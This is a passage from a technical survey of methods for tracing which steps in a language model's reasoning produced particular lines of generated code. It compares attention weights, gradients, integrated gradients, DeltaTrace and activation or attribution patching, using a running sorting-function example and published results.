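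Repeated names create a more convincing false link. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show the weights of one attention head in Phi-3.5-mini as the model answers a question about a football match. While the model wrote that a kicker had scored from 27, 21 and 25 yards, the head put high weights on those three numbers in the article. In a programming task, a head of this kind would probably attend to `unique_vals` in all three steps while the model wrote that name in L5. The head may really be copying the name, but it would be a mistake to infer from the weight on S1 that S1 led to the sort.

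### The size of the value vectors

A head adds up weighted vectors, so a token's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as its weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a simple case: a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as the full weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the contribution of position j to position i as:

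contribution(i, j) = a(i, j) × ‖f(x_j)‖

Here f(x_j) is the value at position j after the head's output matrix, and the bars denote its length. With invented numbers for one head just before `reverse`, the ranking changes completely:

| Token | Weight | Vector length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Full stop after S2 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| "descending" in S3 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

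Kobayashi and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Across 992 passages from Wikipedia, full stops, commas and BERT's special markers had large weights but generally small contributions. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the marker that separates passages and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length, but their weights showed no such pattern.

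*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports unusually short value vectors for the first token. The token's key vector is short too, but the token receives a high weight because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

Using contributions instead of weights should therefore remove many false links to sinks, but it won't correct for nearby text or repeated names. A long vector also doesn't prove influence, because later layers may not use it, or the vector may raise the probabilities of `reverse` and its alternatives equally.

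### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had doubts about attention weights before today's language models existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks with a single attention layer to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their analysis concerned BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions before the attention layer combines the results. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: gradients, and the change in the prediction when they removed the word.

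The agreement was weak, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across datasets, the average tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for removing words.

Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that would produce the same prediction. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but another set highlighted "was" and left the model's score at 0.01. They argued that the two words can't both be the main reason for the prediction, so the weights should not count as an explanation.

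Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the search for new weights. Jain and Wallace had picked these weights separately for each text, without changing the parameters that compute them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original models but with different attention weights. They then tested both sets of weights in a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, this network's F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. On hospital records of anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals. They concluded that attention can provide an explanation, but not necessarily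 the only one.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) took a middle position. They changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that attention "noisily predicts" how important an input is, but that gradient-based rankings predicted importance better in many cases.

As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, the dispute mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with one attention mechanism, so its figures don't transfer to models with hundreds of heads. One of Jain and Wallace's comparisons is still useful. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a network that processed each word separately, the average agreement between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that weights follow importance more closely before the vectors mix, and in a transformer they mix in every layer.

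### Attention from all later tokens

Some attention scores measure how much attention a token attracts overall, and these are easy to mistake for links between particular tokens. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting code models as they write. The tool first aligns the model's tokens with the grammar of the code, using a syntax tree built by the parser Tree-Sitter. It considers matching a token to any unit of the tree that contains the token or whose start or end the token overlaps. When several units qualify, it chooses by a fixed order of priority that puts identifiers ahead of delimiters. Users can then view attention by token, expression, statement, line or block. This solves part of the problem of choosing code spans, though so far only for Python.

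One of the tool's measures is attention mass. For token i in a sequence of N tokens, each head has:

attention mass(i) = (1/(N − 1)) × sum, over all later tokens j, of a(j, i)

Esmaeili and Fard describe attention mass as a measure of how much a token continues to influence later decisions. But the sum covers every later token, so a high value for "descending" doesn't show whether L2, L5 or another part of the plan attended to it. In the Qwen3-32B run with 7,430 tokens of reasoning and 103 of code, the code makes up about 1.4% of the output, so the attention mass of an early note would come almost entirely from other reasoning.

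The divisor also gives late tokens less mass, because it stays the same however few tokens follow. In a text of 101 tokens, a token that gets a weight of 0.1 from every later token has a mass of 0.10 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes 91st.

TokenScope also lists the earlier tokens that a chosen token attends to and draws a heatmap of attention between units of code. These displays come closer to linking code to earlier reasoning. But in the published demonstrations, small Qwen models complete a sorting function without a plan, and Esmaeili and Fard don't test whether any of the attention scores predict what happens when a token changes.

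Bogdan and colleagues also combine attention from later text, but only through selected heads. For each head, they measured how much attention each sentence in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's mathematical reasoning received from sentences at least four places later. They then computed the kurtosis of each head's values, which is high when a few values stand far above the rest, and called the heads with high kurtosis "receiver heads". The top 16 tended to attend to the same sentences, with a mean correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Sentences that stated plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work received the most attention, and calculations received very little.

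Receiver heads seem to matter for the model's performance. On 32 mathematics problems, disabling 512 of them reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling 512 other heads, matched by layer as far as possible, reduced it to 37%. But disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference, so strong attention from a few heads may be redundant. A sentence's receiver-head score also correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences when the model regenerated the text.

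Bogdan and colleagues warn that a sentence's position confounds this score. Attention weights sum to one, so later sentences share them with more earlier sentences, which lowers their scores. Later sentences are also closer, on average, to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. They see no reason to expect these two effects to cancel, and excluding the nearest sentences is only a partial correction. They add that receiver heads are not necessarily suited to finding links between individual sentences. A high score for S1 might mean that the model attended to it throughout the program, but it wouldn't link S1 to L2 specifically.

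### Learning which heads to trust

AT2, the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, uses experiments to decide how much each head should count. It gives every head h a coefficient θ_h and computes:

AT2 score(S, C) = sum, over all heads h, of θ_h × score_h(S, C)

With equal coefficients, this amounts to average attention. To learn better ones for a given model, Cohen-Wang and colleagues:

1. Collect prompts and the model's responses, and treat each earlier token as a source.
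2. Block attention to a random selection of sources, each with probability 1/2, and record the probability of a sentence in the response.
3. Add up the AT2 scores of the remaining sources to predict that probability.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, after a transformation that stretches probabilities onto an unlimited scale.

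Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random selections each, so it takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes through the model. After training, scoring a new text for Llama-3.1-8B took less than half the time of one forward pass, even though the software had to recompute the attention weights, which fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't store.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on reasoning with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, linking sentences in its answers to tokens or sentences in its chain of thought and in any passage that came with the question. The questions came from DROP, which requires reasoning about a passage, and Global Opinions QA, which asks for views on world issues. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much the answer's log-probability fell. The other checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random sources.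 AT2 did better than averaged attention weights and a gradient method on both tests. It performed about as well as a method that needs at least 32 forward passes for every new text.

Coefficients learned from questions in law, logic and mathematics worked about as well as those learned from the test tasks. This is encouraging for programming, but none of the tests involved code.

In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest learned coefficients were in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B they were spread more evenly. No fixed choice of layers would suit all three models, which may be partly why average attention works well for some models and very badly for others, including Phi-3.5-mini.

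AT2 learns from what happens when attention is blocked, so its score predicts how much the code depends on a reasoning step rather than just measuring how much the model attended to it. The text stays fixed during the blocking, so the score predicts only direct effects. AT2 could therefore correctly give S3 a low score for L6 even if S3 shaped that line through L5.

The scores are also additive, so they can't represent interactions between sources. For L4, the prompt and S2 each specify `None`, so blocking either one might change little while blocking both might change a great deal, a pattern that two additive scores can't reproduce.

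Another limitation of every attention-based method is that the weights contribute to the whole distribution over possible next tokens, not just to the token sampled from it. After `sorted(unique_vals` in L5, the model might give a probability of 0.6 to a comma, which leads to `reverse=True`, and 0.4 to a closing bracket, which leaves the list in ascending order. If the bracket is sampled, S3 could still have a high attention score and would look like the source of a sort in the wrong direction.

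## What do gradients of the code's probability show?

Gradients show how the score of the code that the model wrote responds to a change in the embedding of a word in the plan. They are calculated backward from that score, so they differ depending on whether the model wrote `reverse=True` or a closing bracket. The attention weights just before that choice are the same in both cases. A gradient is evidence that the score depends on the word, but either for a change too small to match any real edit or relative to a baseline that the analyst has to choose.

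### Scoring one word

In this example, the code span is `, reverse=True` in L5, including the comma, and the possible source is "descending" in S3. F is the span's target score, and x is the embedding of "descending", assuming that the word is a single token. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives g, the vector of derivatives of F with respect to each entry of x. One backward pass produces such a vector for every earlier token.

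There are several ways to reduce g to a single number:

saliency = ‖g‖

input times gradient = x · g

integrated gradients = (x − x′) · (average of g along the straight line from x′ to x)

Suppose the embedding had only two entries, with x = (2, 1) and g = (0.3, −0.4). The saliency would be 0.5, the length of g. (Some researchers add up the absolute values instead, which gives 0.7.) Input times gradient would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

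Saliency measures how sensitive F is to a tiny change in a word's embedding, but not whether the word raises or lowers F. Input times gradient has a sign, and it estimates how much F would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming F changes at a constant rate. That assumption is usually poor in a deep network.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which avoids the assumption by computing the gradient at many points between a baseline x′ and the real input. It can therefore detect a word whose effect has levelled off by the time the embedding reaches its real value. The scores of all the tokens add up to F at the input minus F at the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of that difference, and they recommend checking the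 sum each time.

If the baseline differs from the input only by replacing "descending" with "ascending", completeness means that the integrated gradients score for "descending" equals the difference between the target scores for the input and the baseline, which two forward passes would also give. Integrated gradients is worth the extra computation only when many tokens change together and the analyst wants to divide the difference among them.

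None of these calculations changes the generated text, so the scores describe only direct effects.

### Confident predictions

The most awkward error occurs when the model is sure of its next token. If z_y is the model's output for token y before the softmax (its logit) and p is the token's probability, then:

∂ log p / ∂z_y = 1 − p

Every gradient of log p includes a factor of this kind. Suppose the model gives the comma after `sorted(unique_vals` a probability of 0.6 and then, having written the comma, gives `reverse` 0.98. The factors are 0.4 and 0.02, so an analyst who scores only the word `reverse` will find almost nothing, because the model was much more likely to write something else at the comma. But if S3 had raised the comma's probability to 0.99, its factor would be 0.01, forty times smaller than before. A step that settles a choice more firmly therefore tends to have a weaker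 gradient.

Experiments on older networks show how severe this kind of flattening can be. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested small recurrent networks with hand-set weights, so the researchers knew which inputs mattered. As they pushed the networks' internal units closer to their limits, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 100%, but the share of blank heatmaps rose from 0.2% to 92.3%. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports similar flattening in a network that predicted the next word of a text. The plain gradient gave a slightly negative score there, which contradicted the researchers' intuition.

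One remedy is to differentiate the logit instead of the log-probability. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains that this removes the factor p(1 − p) that the softmax adds to the gradient of a probability. However, adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that altering an image classifier can badly distort its logit-based heatmaps without changing its outputs.

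The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoid both problems. Their derivative with respect to z_y is 1 however confident the model is, and they depend only on probabilities. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) proposes them for tracing outputs to training data, but the argument about logits applies here too. A derivative of 1 at the logit doesn't guarantee a useful gradient at the embeddings, because the gradient can still shrink in the layers between them.

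The choice of code span also matters more with log-odds. Near-certain tokens such as `=` and `(` add little to the gradient of a whole line's log-probability, although averaging over the line would still dilute the comma's contribution. Those tokens count fully with log-odds, and most of them depend on Python's syntax or the code above, so it is safer to score the comma alone, or `, reverse=True`, than the whole line.

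### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of zeros for text, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings. But *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports no discernible pattern in its integrated gradients and suggests that the zero baseline was the main cause.

A common alternative baseline is the padding token, which fills unused space in a batch of texts. But *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out that its embedding is untrained and could happen to be close to that of a meaningful word. Ideally, the model's output at the baseline is near zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) tested sequences of up to 100 tokens and reported an output of 1.12 for padding tokens and 0.07 for mask tokens, which stand for missing words when models such as BERT are trained. Most code models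 have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that models which write from left to right never learn to treat any embedding as an absence of information.

The choice of baseline also changes what the attribution measures. If the baseline blanks out the prompt and the whole plan, F may fall mostly because the text no longer mentions sorting, and "descending" will get part of the credit for the code sorting at all. A baseline that replaces "descending" with "ascending" isolates the direction of the sort. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, recommends replacements that fit the context and look like natural text. That advice is for methods that swap whole words, but it suits this case well.

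The theory behind integrated gradients doesn't settle which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from axioms, such as giving equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives alternative sets of axioms. All of these take the baseline as given. The equal-credit axiom also gives an odd result for overdetermined code. If the prompt and S2 played identical roles in producing `None` in L4, they would get equal scores, even if deleting either one alone changed nothing.

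### From words to a reasoning step

The natural way to score a step is to add up the signed scores of its tokens, because this preserves completeness. Adding up absolute values ignores the direction of each token's influence and can reverse the meaning of a link. Suppose the plan contained S3* but the model wrote `reverse=True` anyway. The word "ascending" would probably have a large negative score, since it made that code less likely. Without the sign, S3* would look like a strong source of `reverse=True`, even though the two contradict each other.

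As with attention weights, summing gradient scores over a step favours long steps, and averaging them dilutes a single important word. Scores from texts of different lengths are also hard to compare. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) computed saliency and input times gradient for the final answers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on four sets of 50 questions covering arithmetic, common sense, coin flips and film reviews. When the prompt called for reasoning before the answer, the important words in the question had lower scores on every dataset and by every measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that the longer text diluted the scores. With reasoning, the scores also changed less when they reworded the questions, which would be desirable in links between steps and code. But the model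 was too small for reasoning to improve its accuracy on most of the tasks, and different gradient methods gave significantly different values.

### Finding the requirement a model ignored

In *Code Gradients*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo applied gradients to code generation, but for requirements in the prompt rather than steps in a plan. They hypothesized that the code is least likely to meet the requirement with the weakest gradients. In their opening example, CodeLlama had to write a function that generates a six-character string with at least one number and a repeated character. The code didn't guarantee a number, and that requirement had the lowest score.

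The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the task description into separate requirements by hand.
2. Compute the length of the gradient for every pair of input and output tokens, using SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.
3. Keep each input token's highest value over the whole program.
4. Pool these values within each requirement, by taking either the average or the maximum. Two further versions first discard unusually high values, because commas and line breaks sometimes had very large gradients.
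5. Ask the model to rewrite the code with close attention to the requirement that has the lowest pooled value.

North and colleagues tested four models on the 164 Python problems in HumanEval. As a control, they also asked the models for a rewrite focused on a randomly chosen requirement. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with maximum pooling, the most successful version overall.

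| Model | First attempt | Rewrite, lowest gradient | Rewrite, random requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 1B | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| WizardCoder 3B | 13.4 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.7 | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 43.3 | 43.9 | 43.3 |

One problem is worth 0.6 points, so each model gained between one and four problems. Across the four models, the gradient-guided rewrites fixed 24 programs and broke 13 that had been correct. One of the broken programs was supposed to add up certain elements among the first k in a list. After a reminder about "the first k elements", the model started the running total at the sum of those k elements instead of zero. When North and colleagues asked for rewrites only of programs that had failed their tests, choosing a requirement at random often worked as well as using the gradients, or better.

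The results only weakly support the hypothesis, which the experiment tests only indirectly. A rewrite can succeed just because the model gets a second attempt, and the pass rates don't show how often the lowest-scoring requirement was the unmet one. A low gradient is also ambiguous, since it could come from a requirement that the model followed with near certainty. The scores can't link a requirement to a particular line because the third step keeps only the highest value over the whole program.

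### Integrated gradients over long reasoning

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, scored pieces of reasoning instead of requirements. The target was the correct final answer to a mathematics problem, and the sources were segments of the chain of thought, divided at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They used R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B to compute integrated gradients from a padding baseline with 50 points. For a segment of N tokens, they defined two measures:

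strength = (sum of absolute token scores) / √N

consistency = |sum of signed token scores| / (sum of absolute token scores)

A segment with token scores of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 has a strength of 0.9/√3, or about 0.52, and a consistency of 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. Dividing by √N reduces the advantage of long segments but doesn't remove it. If every token has the same score, a segment of 100 tokens still has twice the strength of one with 25.

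The strongest 30–40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. Wang and colleagues treated a segment as important if it was among the strongest and its consistency was at most 0.8. They reasoned that a segment has both positive and negative scores when it weighs alternatives, whereas scores that all have the same sign often come from superficial restatement. As a check, they added the segments to the prompt one at a time and sampled 32 answers after each addition. The important segments raised the share of correct answers more than the others did.

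They then used the scores to choose training material. They fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on only the important segments of 817 solutions. When the model always chose its most probable token, its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.9%, compared with 44.8% after training on the full solutions and 45.1% after training on random segments. With random sampling, the differences were smaller, with averages of 51.7%, 50.9% and 50.8% respectively. Selecting segments by strength alone also reached 46.9%, so the consistency rule didn't make the model's answers more accurate, though it did shorten them. These gains are only indirect evidence that the scores identify the segments that produced an answer.

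The consistency rule would be a poor filter for links to code. If nearly every word in S3 supports `reverse=True`, the step's consistency will be close to 1, and the rule will discard the step the analyst is looking for.

Wang and colleagues say that integrated gradients capture both direct and indirect influence. They argue that removing one segment often changes little because the later text still contains what followed from it. Integrated gradients fade in all the segments together, so an early segment can get credit at points where the later ones are still faint. But the later text is always what the model wrote after the original segment. The method doesn't measure what the model would have written after a different segment, so it can't give the total effect.

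### DeltaTrace

Noise can also build up when an analyst applies gradients to a whole response, because this means combining scores from many separate predictions (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, 2026). *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with one measurement, the change in the response's summed log-probability when part of the prompt is masked, and divides that change among the masked tokens.

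The method runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with an end-of-sequence token in place of every source token. The quantity to explain is ΔF = F₁ − F₀, where F₁ is the target score in the original run and F₀ is the score in the second, or reference, run. ΔF is positive if masking the sources makes the response less probable.

Ordinary backpropagation can't divide ΔF exactly, because a derivative is the slope of a tangent, which describes only the immediate surroundings of the original run. DeltaTrace replaces it with the slope of a secant, the straight line through two points on a curve. If an activation function turns a₀ into h₀ in the reference run and a₁ into h₁ in the original run, its slope is:

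(h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

Multiplying this secant slope by the change in a gives exactly the change in h. Linear layers keep their ordinary weights because their tangent and secant slopes are equal.

Attention needs another rule, because the weight and the value can both change. Suppose a head's weight on "descending" is 0.2 in the reference run and 0.6 in the original, while one entry of the value vector goes from 1 to 3. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity, so it attributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the change in value and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the change in weight, which add up to 1.6. Derivatives from the original run would give 2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, 50% more than the real change. A similar rule for the softmax accounts for how raising one attention weight lowers the others.

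Starting from a slope of 1 at F, the method carries these slopes back through the network to the embeddings. If m_i is the slope that arrives at token i, the token's score is:

A_i = m_i · (original embedding − end-of-sequence embedding)

The scores add up to ΔF, so the sum of the scores in a sentence is that sentence's signed share of the change. A negative score means that the token made the response less probable. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, far fewer passes than integrated gradients requires with 50 points.

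Splitting a joint change equally between the weight and the value is a convention, and other splits would also add up to the exact total. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to earlier methods based on finite slopes because the chain rule of calculus doesn't generally hold for them, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can get different scores for the same input. The same objection probably applies to DeltaTrace.

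Liang and colleagues evaluated the scores with two deletion metrics. For RISE, they ranked the source tokens by score and masked them in 20 steps, starting with the highest. After each step they measured the target score of the same response, rescaled so that 1 is the score with the full prompt and 0 is the score with every source token masked. RISE is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. With only four steps, a good ranking might give rescaled scores of 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, for an area of 0.2, while a steady decline would give an area of 0.5.

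The second metric, MAS (Magnitude Aligned Scoring), also takes into account the sizes of the attribution scores. At each masking step, the curve's value is the remaining target score plus the gap between that score and the remaining share of positive attribution. If masking has cut the target score to 0.2 but half of the positive attribution remains, the value is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. MAS is the area under this curve after rescaling.

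On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. For some of these tasks, the table compares DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, which traces importance back through the intermediate text.

| Task | RISE, DeltaTrace | RISE, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.232 | 0.349 | 0.332 | 0.446 |
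| MoreHopQA (combining facts) | 0.070 | 0.128 | 0.155 | 0.205 |
| MV-V8 (retrieve eight values of one key) | 0.116 | 0.183 | 0.172 | 0.248 |
| MQ-Q2 (retrieve the values of two keys) | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.118 | 0.163 |
| MQ-Q8 (retrieve the values of eight keys) | 0.429 | 0.352 | 0.605 | 0.427 |

FlashTrace did better on the deletion test, with a lower RISE on all three tasks that asked for several keys, and its lead grew with the number of keys. But DeltaTrace found more of the relevant text on MQ-Q8, where its top-scoring 10% of tokens contained 13.6% of the annotated evidence, compared with 7.7% for FlashTrace. The deletion test masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses for its reference run, which may favour DeltaTrace over methods that don't use such a run.

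These experiments all attribute the response to tokens in the prompt. They score the model's reasoning as part of the response and don't attribute anything to it. The 13 tasks cover retrieval, tracking variable assignments, questions that combine several facts, and mathematics, but none involves generating code.

An analyst could adapt the method by treating the plan and earlier code as context, then masking the plan and scoring one code span. The result would depend heavily on what else was left unmasked. For example, the credit S2 gets for L4 would depend on whether the analyst also masked the prompt's request for `None`.

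## What do activation patching and attribution patching show?

Activation patching replaces one activation inside the model with the value it had on a different input, then runs the rest of the model again to see how the code's probability changes. This measures the effect directly, whereas gradient methods estimate it. But the effect depends on the choice of the other input, and each activation needs its own run. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate many of these effects at once, though its estimates can be badly wrong.

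### Three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs of the model. In the running example, every run has the same prompt, the same S1 and S2, and the same code up to `ordered = sorted(unique_vals` in L5:

1. Run the model with S3 in the plan and save its activations.
2. Run it with S3* instead and record the probabilities of the next token.
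3. Run it with S3* again, but in one layer replace the activation at "ascending" with the one saved at "descending". The later layers then recompute everything that depends on it.

The model's preference for the comma that leads to `reverse=True` over the closing bracket is log P(comma) − log P(bracket). This equals the difference between the two logits, because the softmax divides both by the same total. With invented numbers, the runs might give:

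| Run | P(comma) | P(bracket) | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| S3* | 0.01 | 0.99 | −4.6 |
| S3* with one activation from S3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.2 |

The patch raises the preference by 2.4, or 26% of the 9.2 gap between the first two runs. Zhang and Nanda scale their results the same way, with 0 meaning no recovery and 1 full recovery.

The runs differ only in the wording of one step, so any effect must come from that step, even if the experimenter patches a position in the code. Repeating the patch in later layers would probably show the effect fading at the plan token and growing at later positions, as attention heads carry the direction forward. The code before the comma stays fixed, so the experiment measures only a direct effect.

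The patch can also go the other way, from the S3* run into the S3 run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the two directions test different things. Copying from S3 into S3* tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore `reverse=True`, while copying from S3* into S3 tests whether it is necessary for that output. If two positions both hold the sort direction, either one may be sufficient and neither necessary.

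### Matching the token positions

The two plans must have the same number of tokens. S3 ends with "index 1" and S3* with "index −2", and the minus sign probably adds a token. That would shift every later position by one, so the position of `sorted` in one run might hold the bracket after it in the other. Ending the steps with "the second value from the start" and "the second value from the end" avoids this if the model's vocabulary has single tokens for "start", "end", "descending" and "ascending". Zhang and Nanda also use replacements of equal length.

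*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' responses, patches texts of unequal length by cutting the saved activations to the length of the second text and copying them position by position. With two freely written plans, this would replace one word's activation with that of an unrelated word, and a large effect might only reflect this mismatch.

Adding random noise to the embedding of "descending" removes the need for a matching word, but it can disrupt the model in other ways. Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". On normal sentences, the heads that copy the right name gave it an average attention weight of 0.58. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads switched to the other name but otherwise behaved as before.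 When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring an earlier group of heads brought back the full preference for the right name after the replacement (1.04 on the scale from 0 to 1), but only about half of it after the noise (0.49). Noise also gave erratic results when a small model completed Python docstrings, the task in their study closest to programming.

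### Choosing the output measure

In the table, the patch raises the comma's probability by only 0.09, or 9% of the gap, although it recovers 26% of the preference. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that most patching effects add up in logits, so probabilities exaggerate effects near a tipping point and shrink them elsewhere. A yes-or-no measure, such as whether the program contains `reverse=True`, would be even worse. It would show no effect, because the bracket remains the most probable token after the patch.

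Measuring probabilities can also hide components that make the code in question less likely. The comma has a probability of 0.01 in the S3* run, so no patch can lower it by more than that. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed a head in GPT-2 small when they measured probability, but found it when they measured the logit difference. The head reduces the model's preference for the right name, but the altered sentence had already lowered that name's probability to 0.03.

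Taking a difference also removes effects unrelated to the choice. For example, a patch might make the model less likely to write `.copy()` after `unique_vals`, which would raise the probabilities of both the comma and the bracket. The comma's target score would rise, but the preference would stay the same. A comma could also introduce a `key=` argument, but comparing the target scores of `, reverse=True)` and `)` avoids this problem.

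### What one contrast can show

A large effect at "descending" shows that that position and layer held information about the sort direction, and that the model used it to choose between a comma and a bracket. It doesn't show how important S3 is in general. Both versions of the step call for a sort, so the activations that lead the model to write `sorted` may be nearly the same in both runs, and patching them would change little.

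S1 and S2 come before the altered word, so their activations are identical in the two runs. Patching them has no effect, even if L5 depends heavily on S1 for the name `unique_vals`. A table of patching effects would show S3 as the only source of L5 simply because the experimenter changed nothing else.

Small differences in the contrast can change which components appear to matter. Earlier research identified three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda altered only the second "John", but almost every version of patching found all three when they instead altered the first mentions of the two names.

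Nanda (2023), in *Attribution patching: Activation patching at industrial scale*, recommends using inputs that differ in one key detail. *How to think about activation patching*, an excerpt from the same post, describes a model as a huge collection of circuits (groups of components that work together), many of which are active on any given input. Comparing inputs that differ in one detail isolates the circuits that respond to that detail.

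The experimenter has to patch all of S3's positions together to score it as a whole, because adding up the effects of separate patches doesn't give their combined effect. When Zhang and Nanda patched 3, 5 or 10 adjacent layers of GPT-2 XL together as it completed factual statements, the peak effects were between 1.4 and 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

### The linear estimate

Testing every component by activation patching takes a lot of compute. Patching each of the 1,920 heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at every token of a 14-token step takes 26,880 runs for one code span. Models have far more neurons than heads. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

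Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate. Let M be the output measure, a the activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ the activation from the other run. With δ = a′ − a, activation patching measures:

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

If g is the gradient of M at a, a first-order Taylor expansion treats M as a straight line near a:

M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + g · δ

Subtracting M(a) leaves:

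estimated effect = g · δ

If g is (0.5, −0.2) and δ is (2, −1), the estimate is 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. Two forward passes give the values of δ for all components, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The formula resembles input times gradient, but it estimates the effect of changing an activation to a value from a real run instead of to zero.

A straight-line estimate is unreliable when the output curves between the two values. Suppose the output is a sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the patch moves a from 4 to −4. The output falls from 0.982 to 0.018, a true change of −0.96. But the slope at 4 is only 0.0177, so the estimate is 0.0177 × (−8) = −0.14. Attribution patching would miss 85% of the effect. Patching in the other direction would miss just as much, because the slope at −4 is the same.

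### AtP* and its corrections

Kramár and colleagues show that attention heads can produce this error. When only one key changes, the softmax becomes a sigmoid of that key's dot product with the query. A head might put 98% of its attention on "descending" in the S3 run, but only 2% on that position if the key there came from "ascending". The linear estimate for the key would then be far too small. Attribution patching is therefore likely to miss a link when a head puts nearly all its attention on one word.

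Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

estimate = sum, over positions j, of (new weight on j − old weight on j) × (derivative of M with respect to that weight)

If M rises by 3 for each unit of weight on "descending", and the other weights have no effect, the estimate changes from 3 × (−0.14) = −0.42 to 3 × (−0.96) = −2.88. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On a test prompt pair with Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, this correction accounted for most of the improvement.

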